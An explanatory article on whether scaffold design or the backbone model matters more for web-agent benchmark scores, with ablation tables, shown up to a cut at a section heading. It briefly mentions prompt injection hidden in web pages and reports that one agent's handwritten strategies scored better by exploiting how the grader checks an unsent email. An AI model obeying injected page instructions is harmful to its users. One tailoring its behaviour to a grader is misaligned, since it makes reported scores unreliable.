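# Scaffold or model: what determines how well web agents perform

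## What surrounds the language model in a web agent

A web agent is a language model that operates a web browser to carry out a task for someone, such as filling in a form, ordering a laptop or finding out when a museum opens. The model takes in text, and often images, and produces text, so other software, called the scaffold, has to turn its output into clicks and keystrokes. The scaffold includes all the software around the model: the prompts, the processing of web pages, the list of permitted commands, the record of earlier steps and the loop that connects these parts. Some researchers call it a "harness" instead. The model that the scaffold calls to choose actions is the backbone model.

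Developers can change a web agent's backbone model and its scaffold independently. Researchers disagree about which change now does more to raise the agent's success rate, the share of test tasks it completes. Some think the scaffold is the main limit, some think the model is, and others think success depends mainly on how well the two fit together.

### The loop, followed through one task

Web agents generally run the same loop, which *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) describes. The agent performs an action, receives the resulting page as an observation, and chooses the next action, repeating this until it judges the task complete or reaches a step limit.

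Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel her most recent order in an online shop. The first three commands below come from a trace in *Learn-by-interact* (2025), in which an agent looked up the items in a cancelled order. The step that cancels the order is made up for this example.

1. The scaffold opens the shop's home page and asks the browser for its accessibility tree, a compact outline of the page's labels, roles and controls that browsers keep for screen readers. It puts the outline into a prompt together with the customer's request and the permitted commands. One line of the outline is a "My Account" button with the number 4918 in front of it, and the model writes `click [4918]`.
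2. The scaffold looks up element 4918, clicks it, waits for the page to change and reads the page again. The model writes `click [4922]`, for "My Orders".
3. The next page has a table of orders. In the outline of a similar table in *Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents* (2025), every cell has a line of its own: an order number, a date, a total, the status "Canceled", and then a "View Order" link. The model has to match the right row to the right link. It writes `click [6357]`.
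4. The order page has a "Cancel" button. The model clicks it, and the browser puts up a box asking whether the customer is sure. A native dialog of this kind blocks everything behind it, so the scaffold needs a command for answering it. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, describes a commercial agent that has one, `handle_dialog`.
5. The page now lists the order as cancelled. The model writes `stop`, and the loop ends.

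Without a command for dialogs, this agent would have got stuck at the fourth step, however good its model was. But a model that confused two rows of the table would have cancelled the wrong order under almost any scaffold.

Mistakes also add up. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* that an error can start at any stage of the loop and carry over into later rounds. In one of their examples, a page loads slowly behind a pop-up banner, and the agent assumes the new page has arrived and acts on the wrong person's profile. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.95 and never recovers from a mistake completes a five-step task 77% of the time and a twenty-step task only 36% of the time.

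Real agents do recover from errors, partly because scaffolds help them. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes BrowserGym, a common interface for building and testing web agents. When an action fails in BrowserGym, say because a menu covers the button, the next observation includes the error message. A scaffold also needs rules for ending a run. In *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a run ended after 30 steps, after the model repeated one action more than three times on an unchanged page, or after three invalid commands in a row.

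### The scaffold as a pair of functions

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AGENTOCCAM*, introduced a compact notation for the simplest kind of scaffold. Write h for everything the agent has received up to the current step t, including its instructions and the current page. Write a for the text that the model produces. Then

π(g(aₜ) | hₜ) = π_LLM(aₜ | f(hₜ))

The right-hand side is the probability that the backbone model writes aₜ when it receives f(hₜ), a processed version of the record. The left-hand side is the probability that the whole agent performs g(aₜ), the browser operation that the text leads to. If several wordings lead to the same operation, their probabilities add. In the shop example, f turned the page into a numbered outline and attached the customer's request, and g turned `click [4918]` into a click on a particular button. A scaffold that only reshapes the model's input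 and output is therefore the pair (f, g).

On the input side, BrowserGym's companion toolkit AgentLab shortens the prompt to fit a set length, for instance by dropping older steps or cutting off the bottom of the page. On the output side, BrowserGym's "action mapping" converts a command such as `click("169")` into code for Playwright, a software library for controlling browsers.

Yang and colleagues required f and g to follow fixed rules, and said explicitly that many agents do not fit this form. An agent that searches through alternative paths needs a control program above the model to choose among them and to backtrack. An agent that consults a separate evaluator or a memory module also needs a control program. Vardanyan uses a small, cheap model to trim each page before the main model receives it. *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) generates several candidate actions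 at a step, selects one, and splits some long tasks among parallel sub-agents. These additions are all part of the scaffold, but they go beyond f and g. The difference matters when attributing a performance gain to a scaffold. A scaffold made up only of f and g calls the model once per step, so any improvement has to come from better input, better commands or a different number of steps. A scaffold that samples ten candidates also uses more of the model's computation, which may account for some of its gain.

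### One form field in three formats

An observation is what the model receives about the current page at one step. Vardanyan shows how much its format can vary, using a single text box labeled "Total Weight (kg)" from an online form.

| Format | What the model receives for this field | How it can refer to the field |
|---|---|---|
| Raw HTML | More than 100 lines of nested tags, with `<span class="M7eMe">Total Weight (kg)</span>` and, much further down, `<input type="text" …>` | An identifier that the scaffold has added to the tag |
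| Accessibility tree | A heading line, then `ref=39 textbox "Total Weight (kg) Required question" … required` | `type`, with reference 39 and the text to enter |
| Labelled screenshot | A picture of the page on which the scaffold has drawn a numbered box round the field, say number 5 | `click 5` |

HTML is the code the browser uses to draw the page, and most of those hundred lines handle styling and layout. Researchers often call the labelled screenshot "Set-of-Marks".

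Models measure their input in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) studied ServiceNow, a business platform whose pages run from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens of HTML even after basic cleaning. On the same platform, Enomoto and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 an average of 56,653 tokens per step as HTML, 6,720 as an accessibility tree, and 7,446 as a tree with a screenshot. On simulated shops and forums, Yang and colleagues measured about 2,200 tokens per step for a plain agent reading accessibility trees. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues warn that a tree can exceed 100,000 tokens and raw HTML a million.

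Every shortened version of a page leaves something out. The accessibility tree may not record which elements cover others, and it depends on the site's own labels. Vardanyan found well-known form builders that use unlabelled buttons to control their date pickers. Programs such as Google Sheets and Figma draw most of their content on a canvas, so the tree lists little of it. Labelled screenshots show the canvas, but the scaffold places its boxes by reading the page's elements, so it has little to label there. In a date picker with cells 24 pixels wide, the labels also overlap so much that they are unreadable. Researchers disagree about which format works best for which model.

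### Commands, and how they reach the page

The action space is the set of commands that the model may issue. Zhou and colleagues defined one that many later scaffolds have trimmed or extended. It has commands for the page itself (click, hover, type, press a key combination, scroll), for tabs (open, close, switch) and for addresses (go to a URL, go back, go forward), and their prompt adds `stop` for submitting an answer. BrowserGym offers these and more, including arbitrary Python code. Code lets the model do nearly anything the browser can do, but it also means running programs that no one has checked.

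Grounding means turning a command into an operation on the right element. The usual method uses the numbers in the outline. If the observation contains `[1582] Add to Cart`, the model writes `click [1582]`, so it only has to choose the button from a list. Alternatively, the model can give the coordinates of a point on the screen, which works on a canvas or a drawing but requires precision on small targets.

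Numbered references can go out of date when a page changes. In Vardanyan's example, a "Cancel" button has reference 10, and a moment later a "Delete" button replaces it under the same reference. An agent working from the older outline would then click "Delete" when it meant to click "Cancel". The remedy was to attach a version number to every reference and refuse any command whose version is out of date. A stronger model would help little here, because nothing in its observation shows that the page has changed.

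### History and persistent memory

BrowserGym builds each observation from only the current view of the page, so the scaffold has to add the model's earlier actions to the prompt if the model is to use them. The history is the part of the earlier record that the scaffold puts back into the prompt during the same task.

Keeping the full history in the prompt is simple but expensive. In Vardanyan's example, a task of 20 actions with a 10,000-token page outline at each step leaves more than 200,000 tokens in the prompt by the end. Scaffolds therefore select what to keep. Drouin and colleagues built an agent with separate switches for including past actions, past error messages and the model's own past reasoning. Vardanyan keeps only the latest page and has the model write a short note with every command, for instance that the confirmation page has loaded and the order number is 12345.

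Persistent memory lasts from one task to the next. It might be a map of a site, or a routine that worked before. Oyamada and colleagues fill theirs by recording a consenting user's ordinary browsing and distilling it into task lists and wiki pages, which the agent can search when an instruction is unclear. In the shop example, history is what stops the agent from pressing "Cancel" twice. A note from last month that this shop refuses to cancel an order once it has shipped would be persistent memory. (Vardanyan uses "persistent memory" for the notes the model writes to itself, but those serve a single task and so belong to history.)

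### Scaffold effect, model effect and interaction

To find out whether the scaffold or the model matters more, researchers have to change one at a time. The scaffold effect is the change in success rate when only the scaffold changes, and the model effect is the change when only the backbone model changes. Both are measured in percentage points. An ablation is an experiment that adds or removes a single component of the scaffold, such as the history. The numbers in this table are invented.

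| | Plain scaffold | Elaborate scaffold | Scaffold effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 40% | +20 points |
| Newer model | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| **Model effect** | +30 points | +20 points | |

The elaborate scaffold helps both models, but it helps the newer one less, by 10 points rather than 20. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 10 minus 20, or −10 points. Subtracting the two model effects (20 minus 30) gives the same figure. If there were no interaction, the scaffold effect could be reported without specifying the model.

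Suppose a company replaces the older model in the plain scaffold with the newer model in the elaborate one, and its success rate rises from 20% to 60%. If the company changes the model first, the model adds 30 points and the scaffold 10. If it changes the scaffold first, each adds 20. Neither way of dividing the 40 points is the correct one, entirely because the gain from each change depends on whether the other has already been made. The division also depends on which models and scaffolds are compared. Two models released a month apart may differ very little, as two scaffolds that differ in one line of the prompt usually will. A claim that one part matters more than the other therefore applies only to some range of models and scaffolds.

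A change to the scaffold does not always affect different models in the same way. Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with and without a sentence in the prompt telling the model to answer "N/A" if it believed the task to be impossible. Removing the sentence raised GPT-4's score by 2.71 points, from 11.70% to 14.41%, and lowered GPT-3.5's by 2.59 points, from 8.75% to 6.16%. The gap between the models therefore grew from 2.95 points to 8.25, an interaction of 5.30 points. With the sentence, GPT-4 wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks, whereas without it, GPT-3.5 hardly ever recognised an impossible one. On a test of 812 tasks, a score near 10% has a standard error of about one point, so neither model's change is far outside the noise. The evidence for the interaction is stronger, at roughly two and a half standard errors.

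### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on this question comes from five benchmarks. Their scores always measure a model and a scaffold together, even when a table lists only the model.

**WebArena** has 812 tasks, which Zhou and colleagues wrote from 241 templates. The tasks run on self-hosted imitations of a shop, a shop's back office, a discussion forum and a code-hosting site, with a map and an encyclopedia alongside. Programs check either the agent's answer or the resulting state of the site. In 2023 the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.4% of the tasks, while computer science students completed 78.2% of a sample. Agents have since closed that gap. In 2026 Oyamada and colleagues reached 75.7% on the full set, and 80.4% on the 179 tasks with human results, after three annotators had checked every automatic grade by hand. Steel.dev's *WebArena* leaderboard, last updated on 27 May 2026, does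 not list that result. WebTactix, a system running on DeepSeek v3.2, leads it with 74.3%.

WorkArena L1 tests office work on ServiceNow: filtering and sorting lists, filling in forms, ordering from a catalogue, and reading charts. It has 33 types of task, each usually run with ten different sets of values, for a total of 330 tasks. Drouin and colleagues started at 42.7% with GPT-4o in 2024, and Enomoto and colleagues reached 73.3% with GPT-5.1 in 2026.

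**Online-Mind2Web** tests agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026) groups the tasks by how many steps people needed, with 83 easy tasks (up to five steps), 143 medium ones, and 74 hard ones (eleven or more). A language model grades each run from selected screenshots and the list of actions. Among the scores that *HyWe* (2026) compiled in October 2026, GPT-5.5 leads with 74.7%, ahead of Qwen3.8-Max with 68.9%.

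**WebVoyager** is older, and top scores on it are now close to the maximum. It has 643 tasks on 15 popular live sites. According to *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026), the original agent completed 44.3% of them from text and 59.1% with screenshots. The highest scores in *HyWe* are 90.6% for GPT-5 with labelled screenshots, 88.5% for GLM-5V-Turbo and 88.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. That GPT-5 agent beats GPT-5.5 by 5.5 points on WebVoyager but trails it by 17 on Online-Mind2Web. The table does not give the scaffold behind GPT-5.5, so the reversal could be due to the models, the scaffolds or the tasks.

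Live sites also change after a benchmark is written. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports results on only 536 of the WebVoyager tasks and 280 of the Online-Mind2Web tasks, because the others had become impossible or outdated or were on sites that blocked the agent. Scores from different years therefore do not cover exactly the same tasks.

**WebGames** is the smallest of the five, with 53 varied browser challenges. Vardanyan's agent completed about 85% of them in 2025, compared with about 50% for earlier agents and 95.7% for people.

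## The view that the scaffold sets the limit

Researchers who hold this view think current models already reason well enough for most web tasks. When an agent fails, they blame the scaffold for showing the model the wrong things or offering it the wrong actions, and they expect a stronger model with the same scaffold to fail too. Vardanyan, who founded the commercial browser agent FillApp, argued in November 2025, after a year of running it, that "the limiting factor is architecture, not LLM capability". By architecture he means both the scaffold and the decision to build narrow agents instead of general ones.

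The best experiment supporting this view is an older one from 2024, in which Yang and colleagues rebuilt a plain agent's input and output without changing its model. Its success rate on WebArena rose from 16.5% to 43.1%. The rebuilt agent is AgentOccam, for which they wrote the f and g notation.

### Vardanyan's case from a working product

Vardanyan thinks most web agent failures come from what is lost when an agent uses pages designed for people. People take in a whole layout at a glance, notice when a page is still loading and see which box lies on top of which. An agent instead gets a series of still descriptions and responds with separate commands.

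His clearest example is the date picker. In October 2025 he tried ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, on calendars like the ones in Google Forms. It often failed to select the right day and sometimes spent several minutes trying. He concluded that Atlas works from screenshots and has to hit each tiny cell by sight, which would be unnecessary with numbered references. OpenAI does not disclose how Atlas works, so this diagnosis is a guess from its behaviour. The failure could also be attributed to the model, since one that could locate small targets precisely would have managed with the screenshot.

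In another of Vardanyan's examples, agents often worked through timed tasks one slow step at a time, because a model cannot track how long its actions take. Once the prompt included the duration of each call, three to five seconds, they grouped their commands and replanned to meet the deadline. He reports this from experience and gives no success rates.

Most of his measurements concern cost and speed, including the savings from grouped actions and a compressed history. Much of the rest of his argument concerns security. An attacker can hide instructions to the agent in a web page, which is known as prompt injection, and he argues that only code outside the model can reliably block the harmful action. These are good reasons to care about scaffolds, but they do not settle what limits the success rate, because an agent can become cheaper and safer without completing more tasks.

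Vardanyan compares his agent's 85% on WebGames (45 of 53 challenges) with the 50% scored by the best agent that the benchmark's makers had tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro running in an open-source scaffold named Browser Use. With 53 tasks, the 35-point gap is about four standard errors, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

But he did not hold the model fixed, and he never names the model behind the 85%. He ran his cost measurements, one of which used a WebGames shopping challenge, with GPT-5.1, which was released months after Gemini 2.5 Pro. He credits the gap partly to the main model's reasoning, along with the tools and the architecture. The 35-point gap therefore combines the scaffold's effect with a possible effect of the model, and the size of each is unknown. The tasks may also have differed. A later version of *WebGames* has 150 challenges, and the best system completed 48% of them. If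 that is the source of the "about 50%", the two agents faced different sets of challenges.

The choice of model can make a large difference on this benchmark. *WebGames* (Thomas, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the original version, reports scores from 13.7% to 41.2% for several 2024 models run in the same scaffold, a gap of 27.5 points.

Vardanyan's list of failures is also a problem for his thesis. Five of the eight challenges that his agent failed require very exact vision, such as copying a pattern pixel by pixel, and he says that these test the model's own vision. Two more are arcade games that require reactions in under a second. The last requires steering the cursor continuously at a controlled speed, which no command in his action space can do. As he stresses, none of the eight seems to be a failure of reasoning, but vision is also a capability of the model, and much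 of the delay in the arcade games comes from waiting for the model to respond. His results support the narrower claim that reasoning is no longer the main obstacle on short browser puzzles.

### What AgentOccam changed

Yang and colleagues offered a different explanation for why scaffolds matter. Language models learn mostly from static text, so they have seen few page outlines full of element numbers and few commands for hovering a mouse. Yang and colleagues designed their agent, AgentOccam, to bring its input and output closer to what a model already knows. Rival agents at the time relied on worked examples in the prompt, additional modules or searches through alternative paths, but AgentOccam used none of these.

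AgentOccam first reduced the action space. Of WebArena's twelve official commands, it kept only `click`, `type` and `go_back`. It removed the command for doing nothing, the three for tabs, and `go_forward`. It also removed `goto`, because models are poor at remembering which address leads to which page, and `hover` and `press`, because they require knowing where the mouse is or which shortcuts a site supports. The agent could also select a drop-down option with one click, without opening the menu first.

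They were replaced by `note`, which records a fact the task will need later, and `go_home`, which returns to the page that lists all the sites. The `stop` command, which the plain agent's code already accepted, became official.

Scrolling was the last of the old commands to be removed. AgentOccam reports that models scroll up and down when they are stuck, because scrolling is harmless and easy to undo. It therefore gives the model the entire page at once.

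That makes the observation longer, so the next change condenses the text. An accessibility tree often lists the same label twice, once as plain text and once as a link. AgentOccam merges the text "My Account" and the link "My Account" into one line. It also converts tables to Markdown, a simple way of formatting plain text, so that a product, its price and its quantity sit on one line, separated by vertical bars. The tree spreads them over several lines, each labelled as a grid cell.

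Each time the model acts, it lists the page elements that mattered, which are called "pivotal" elements. The scaffold keeps these in the history, along with the elements directly above, beside and below them in the page's structure, and drops the rest of the page. In one example, the agent has to find the email address of the dean of engineering at Stanford. It starts on Google's home page and types a query. The history in the next prompt includes the search box and its buttons, but not the links to Gmail, advertising or the privacy policy.

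The final addition is a planning tree with the task as its root. The model uses `branch` to add a sub-plan and `prune` to abandon one and return to an earlier plan. In one task, the agent had to open the user's most recently updated issue with "feature" in the title and check whether it was closed. The agent made a sub-plan for reaching the list of issues, then one for searching it and one for opening the result. Whenever a new sub-plan begins, the scaffold removes the steps of earlier sub-plans from the prompt.

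All of these changes stay within f and g.

### The gains, step by step

Yang and colleagues added these changes one after another and ran all 812 WebArena tasks each time with GPT-4-Turbo.

| Scaffold (each row adds to the one above) | Success rate | Gain in points | Steps per task | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 16.5% | | 6.2 | 2,210 |
| Fewer actions, some new ones | 25.9% | +9.4 | 13.3 | 1,652 |
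| Whole page instead of scrolling | 31.7% | +5.8 | 12.7 | 3,376 |
| Page text merged and reformatted | 37.1% | +5.4 | 12.0 | 2,891 |
| Pivotal elements replayed | 38.2% | +1.1 | 8.6 | 3,051 |
| Planning tree | 43.1% | +4.9 | 9.0 | 2,931 |

The total scaffold effect is 26.6 points. The standard error of a difference between two such scores is about two points, so chance cannot plausibly explain the total, though it might explain the smaller steps.

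AgentOccam did better than the plain agent while reading more text, in a cleaner form, so its result does not prove that shorter observations work better. The finished agent receives a third more text per step. Multiplied by the number of steps, that comes to about 26,000 tokens per task, against 14,000 for the plain agent. Enomoto and colleagues have since found that stronger models can do better with full HTML than with the shorter accessibility tree.

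To see whether the gains depended on the model, the paper repeated the series with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller, cheaper Google model. It ran 190 tasks once each, one from each group of similar tasks.

| Scaffold | GPT-4-Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Model effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 14.2% | 11.6% | 2.6 |
| Fewer actions, some new ones | 25.8% | 23.2% | 2.6 |
| Whole page instead of scrolling | 30.0% | 24.2% | 5.8 |
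| Page text merged and reformatted | 34.7% | 30.0% | 4.7 |
| Pivotal elements replayed | 36.8% | 32.1% | 4.7 |
| Planning tree | 44.2% | 33.7% | 10.5 |
| **Scaffold effect in points** | **+30.0** | **+22.1** | |

These figures support the scaffold view. Changing the scaffold raised one model's score by 30.0 points and the other's by 22.1, whereas changing the model made a difference of between 2.6 and 10.5 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash in the full scaffold beat GPT-4-Turbo in the plain one by 19.5 points. Anyone running the plain agent in 2024 would have gained far more from rewriting its scaffold than from switching between these two models.

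The last column supports this view less well. If the models were already good enough and only the scaffold held them back, their scores should converge as the scaffold improves. Instead, the gap was smallest in the plain scaffold, at 2.6 points, and largest in the finished one, at 10.5. A natural explanation is that a poor scaffold limits both models, and the difference between them emerges as the scaffold improves. But the evidence for this is weak, because the gap grew by 7.9 points with a standard error of about six, and most of that growth appears only in the final row.

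### Where the first gain came from

Cutting the action space gave the largest single gain, both on the full benchmark and for each model on the 190 tasks. This first change also introduced new commands and more than doubled the average run, from 6.2 steps to 13.3. The gain therefore may not have come from removing commands that distracted the model, even though `goto` and `hover`, which were removed, accounted for 15% of the plain agent's recorded commands.

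The plain agent's runs were short. With GPT-4-Turbo, they ended after about five browser commands on the full benchmark. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the agent issued 189 commands across 190 tasks, about one per task. The published counts do not show how many of these runs ended with an answer and how many the loop cut off, but either way, an agent that issues one command can complete very few tasks on these sites. After the first change, the same model averaged twelve steps per task.

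So part of the first gain may have come from agents that kept going. That would still be a scaffold effect, since nothing else had changed, but a much less interesting lesson than the one about distracting commands. Yang and colleagues did not run the right control, a plain agent with all twelve commands and a firm instruction to persist.

The starting point also affects how the scaffold effect compares with the model effect. Measured from the second row of the table, where the agents no longer quit early, the remaining scaffold changes added 18.4 points to GPT-4-Turbo's score and 10.5 to Gemini's. Gemini's gain equals the model effect in the finished scaffold. The plain agent dates from 2023, and a weak baseline makes any scaffold look better.

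### What the order of the changes hides

An ablation that only adds components measures each one on top of those added before it. The authors cleaned up the page text after replacing the scrolling window with the whole page, so there was more text to clean. In the opposite order, the clean-up might have added less to the total gain and the removal of scrolling more, though the total would have been the same. Five changes can be combined in 32 ways, and the authors tested six of these combinations.

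Replaying pivotal elements added only 1.1 points, but it cut the average run from 12.0 steps to 8.6 and raised the number of runs in which the model issued `stop` from 571 to 801, out of 812. Before this change, many runs evidently repeated the same steps until something cut them off. Part of the planning tree's gain may depend on this change, since the tree also decides which parts of the history to drop.

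The gain from adding planning commands is hard to explain by how often the agent used them. On the full benchmark, it completed 40 more tasks but used `branch` only 34 times and `prune` only 47 times. On the 190 tasks, GPT-4-Turbo used the two commands 15 times in total and completed 14 more tasks, while Gemini used them 102 times and completed only three more. Perhaps the text about plans, which stays in the prompt at every step, changed how GPT-4-Turbo worked even when it issued no planning command. It went back to the previous page 339 times on the full benchmark, up from 94. Chance could also account for much of the difference, since two scores on 190 tasks can easily differ by five points without any real cause.

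The ablation does not separately test some other parts of AgentOccam. Its prompt asks the model to summarise its history and describe the current page before choosing an action. AgentOccam also includes repairs to the code that carries out clicks and typing. If a click fails using an element's exact name, the repaired code tries a looser match and then the element's position on the screen. The baseline agents ran in the same web environment, so these repairs may have helped them too, but the size of the effect is unknown.

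The effects also varied from site to site. Reformatting the page text raised success on the shop's back office from 25.3% to 37.4% but lowered it on the code-hosting site from 35.0% to 26.7%, where the agent sometimes overlooked a simpler solution, according to the AgentOccam paper. On the 48 tasks that span several sites, the plain agent completed eight and AgentOccam, with the whole redesign, completed seven. Tab commands, which AgentOccam had removed, might have been useful for these tasks.

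### Adding hand-written strategies and a judge

SteP, the best agent with public code before AgentOccam, took the opposite approach. It gave the model 14 handwritten strategies for WebArena, each for one kind of task. Yang and colleagues reran SteP with GPT-4-Turbo and got 33.3%, twice the plain agent's score. When they added SteP's strategies to AgentOccam, its score fell from 43.1% to 41.1%.

| Agent, all with GPT-4-Turbo | All tasks | Shop | Shop's back office | Forum |
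|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteP | 33.3% | 33.2% | 32.4% | 52.8% |
| AgentOccam | 43.1% | 40.6% | 45.6% | 61.3% |
| AgentOccam with SteP's strategies | 41.1% | 46.5% | 36.3% | 50.9% |
| AgentOccam with a judge | 45.7% | 43.3% | 46.2% | 67.0% |

SteP's strategies helped in the shop but hurt in the back office and on the forum. One strategy is to open the alphabetical list to see every forum. In one task, the agent had already found a suitable forum but kept leaving it to follow that advice. Some of the benefit in the shop came from knowing how the test is graded. Several tasks require a draft email to the shop's owner, and the grader looks for the text in the unsent form. Most agents fail because they send the email, which empties the form, but SteP's strategy includes an instruction not to press the send button.

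A component that works well in one scaffold can thus be useless or harmful in another. The comparison does not fully isolate the component's effect, because the combined agent also used `hover`, `goto` and `scroll` again, which AgentOccam had removed. Still, it suggests that the gains different papers report for different components cannot simply be added together.

The judge is an addition to AgentOccam beyond f and g. At each step the model proposes every action it considers suitable, and a second call to GPT-4-Turbo weighs their value and risk and selects one. This raised the score by 2.6 points, about the size of the standard error. AgentOccam includes the judge because the model's behaviour varied so much. At key steps the model could produce the right action but often produced a wrong one, such as posting to the first forum that looked vaguely relevant, even though it had the necessary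 information and the right command available. These were errors of judgement, so the argument that models fail only because they lack the right page or button does not cover them, although a defender of the scaffold view can reply that a better scaffold caught some of them.

### How far the result carries

The comparison between 16.5% and 43.1% is fair in most respects. Yang and colleagues corrected the graders for about 80 of the 812 tasks. Some reference answers contained typos, and on five map tasks the grader would have rejected even its own reference answer. They applied the corrected graders to AgentOccam, the plain agent and SteP. They could not do so for WebPilot (37.2%) or Agent Workflow Memory (35.5%). Those scores came from the original reports, which used other versions of GPT-4. AgentOccam's lead over those two therefore reflects differences in scaffold, model and grading.

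The evidence from live websites is much thinner. On 129 WebVoyager tasks with fixed answers, AgentOccam completed 70 and Agent-E, which divides the work among a planner, a browser operator and a reviewer, completed 67, each in a single attempt. The simpler scaffold thus did about as well as the more elaborate one. But the comparison did not include the plain agent, so there is no live-web figure to set beside the 26.6 points.

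AgentOccam removed the scroll command because the models of the day misused it and because the paper assumed that they could not be trained. But many real shops load more products only as the visitor scrolls down, and an agent that cannot scroll will never see those products. The paper suggests that a model could learn to scroll properly with a little training, and that the agent would then need far less text per page. The right scaffold therefore depends on the model. Vardanyan also thinks the scaffold is decisive, but he worked with newer models and gave his agent hovering, key presses, tabs and scrolling, nearly everything that AgentOccam had removed.

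### After AgentOccam

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the model by comparing GPT-4-Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both date from the spring of 2024, so the comparison cannot show how much a better generation of models would add. The study did cover two model families, when most researchers at the time tested only one. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) criticises earlier work on web agents with specialised tools for relying on a single model or a single family.

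*WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) set 532 tedious chores on four of the WebArena sites, such as adding up the comments on a forum's top 40 posts. It tested AgentOccam and a BrowserGym agent with a range of models. GPT-4o, which reached 42.8% on WebArena, scored at most 6.8% on the chores. Newer models scored considerably higher, although even GPT-5 stayed below 50%. Much of this difference is probably due to the model. But the chores mostly test memory, and AgentOccam discards every part of a page that the model did not mark as pivotal, so a scaffold designed to keep a running list might have done better with GPT-4o.

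*Region4Web* (Kwon and Lee, 2026) changed only the observation, as AgentOccam's middle steps did, and tested much newer models. It divides a page into regions by purpose, such as a search form or a list of products, then shows the relevant regions in full and describes the others only by their purpose. This raised GPT-5.1 on WebArena from 45.2% to 47.5% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 39.4% to 41.6%. Gains of about two points are within the noise for a single model, and less than half of what AgentOccam gained from reformatting text. Even without the redesign, GPT-5.1 scored two points above AgentOccam's final result. Newer models may cope better with untidy pages, leaving less for a scaffold to fix. But the two systems reorganise the page in different ways, so the smaller gains could also mean that Region4Web's method is weaker.

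Other recent results also favour the scaffold. *WebChallenger* (2026) reaches 56.5% on WebArena with GLM-4-32B, a modest-sized open model, which is well above AgentOccam's score even when AgentOccam uses its judge. Kwon and Lee measured 40.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in an ordinary agent, while Steel's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* lists WebTactix, which runs on the same model, at 74.3%. That difference of 33.9 points is larger than AgentOccam's gain, and DeepSeek-V3.2 is about a year and a half newer than the model AgentOccam used.

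Two different groups produced those numbers, and WebTactix may spend far more computation on each task. The test sites may also have behaved differently. Without the new observation format, Kwon and Lee's agents completed only 21% to 25% of the map tasks, about half of AgentOccam's rate with GPT-4-Turbo, which suggests that their copy of the map site was harder to use or partly broken. But problems with the map site cannot explain most of the gap. About one task in seven uses the map, so even if DeepSeek-V3.2 had completed every map task, its overall score would have been about 51%, still more than 20 points behind WebTactix.

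## The view that the model sets the limit

In 2024 GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, completed 27.0% of WorkArena L1 in a plain scaffold. A year later GPT-5 completed 79.1% in the same scaffold. The 52.1-point gap is about twice what AgentOccam gained on WebArena from its redesign. Researchers who think the model sets the limit take such results as a sign that most scaffold work is temporary, because a hand-built aid makes up for a weakness that the next model may not have.

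### GenericAgent with nine models

Both scores come from GenericAgent, the default agent in AgentLab. It has many optional parts, and Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues switched most of them off. At each step the model receives the task, the page's accessibility tree, the error message if its last action failed, and all its earlier actions with its reasoning for them. Tags in the tree mark which elements are visible and which are clickable. The prompt also lists the roughly 20 permitted commands and gives an example answer. The model writes its reasoning and then one command. If the scaffold cannot parse the answer, the model gets up to four attempts. On WorkArena it has no screenshot or persistent memory, and it is not prompted to make a plan or criticise its own choice.

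Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues ran six models this way in 2024. In *new-results*, an update to the project's public leaderboard, jaiswala added runs of newer models from August 2025 with the same prompt settings. The table also covers WorkArena L2, whose tasks combine several operations. In one, the agent must find a list of expenses, filter it, and delete the duplicates, keeping the most expensive.

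| Model in GenericAgent | Year of run | WorkArena L1 | WorkArena L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 27.0% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 43.3% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 45.5% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 56.4% | 39.1% |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 56.7% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 2025 | 40.6% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2025 | 60.6% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 63.3% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 79.1% | 69.4% |

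No score in the table has a standard error above 3.3 points, so chance cannot explain the large gaps. GPT-5 leads GPT-4o by 33.6 points on L1 and by 60.9 on L2. We would expect a wider gap on L2 because its tasks are longer and mistakes add up over a run.

WebArena has fewer GenericAgent results, but they point the same way. GPT-4o-mini completed 17.4% of the tasks, GPT-4o 31.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36.2%. In 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 44.6%, slightly more than AgentOccam had got out of GPT-4-Turbo with its redesigned scaffold. (The standard error that jaiswala gives for this run, 2.5 points, fits about 400 tasks, so it probably covered only half of the benchmark.)

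The scaffold varied somewhat, because jaiswala raised the step limit from 15 to 30 for GPT-5's run on L1. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues list a limit of 30 for their runs, so the comparison with the 2024 models is probably fair. But the extra steps may explain some of GPT-5's lead over the other 2025 models on L1. jaiswala notes no such change for L2.

Newer models may also have been trained on the tests. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues raise this possibility because a later version of GPT-4o scored 31.4% on WebArena, while an earlier version scored 23.5% in a very similar agent. They had also added past reasoning to the prompt, so the scaffold could account for part of the gain. No later GenericAgent runs on WorkArena seem to be public, so the series stops before the models of 2026.

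### When the next model does not need the help

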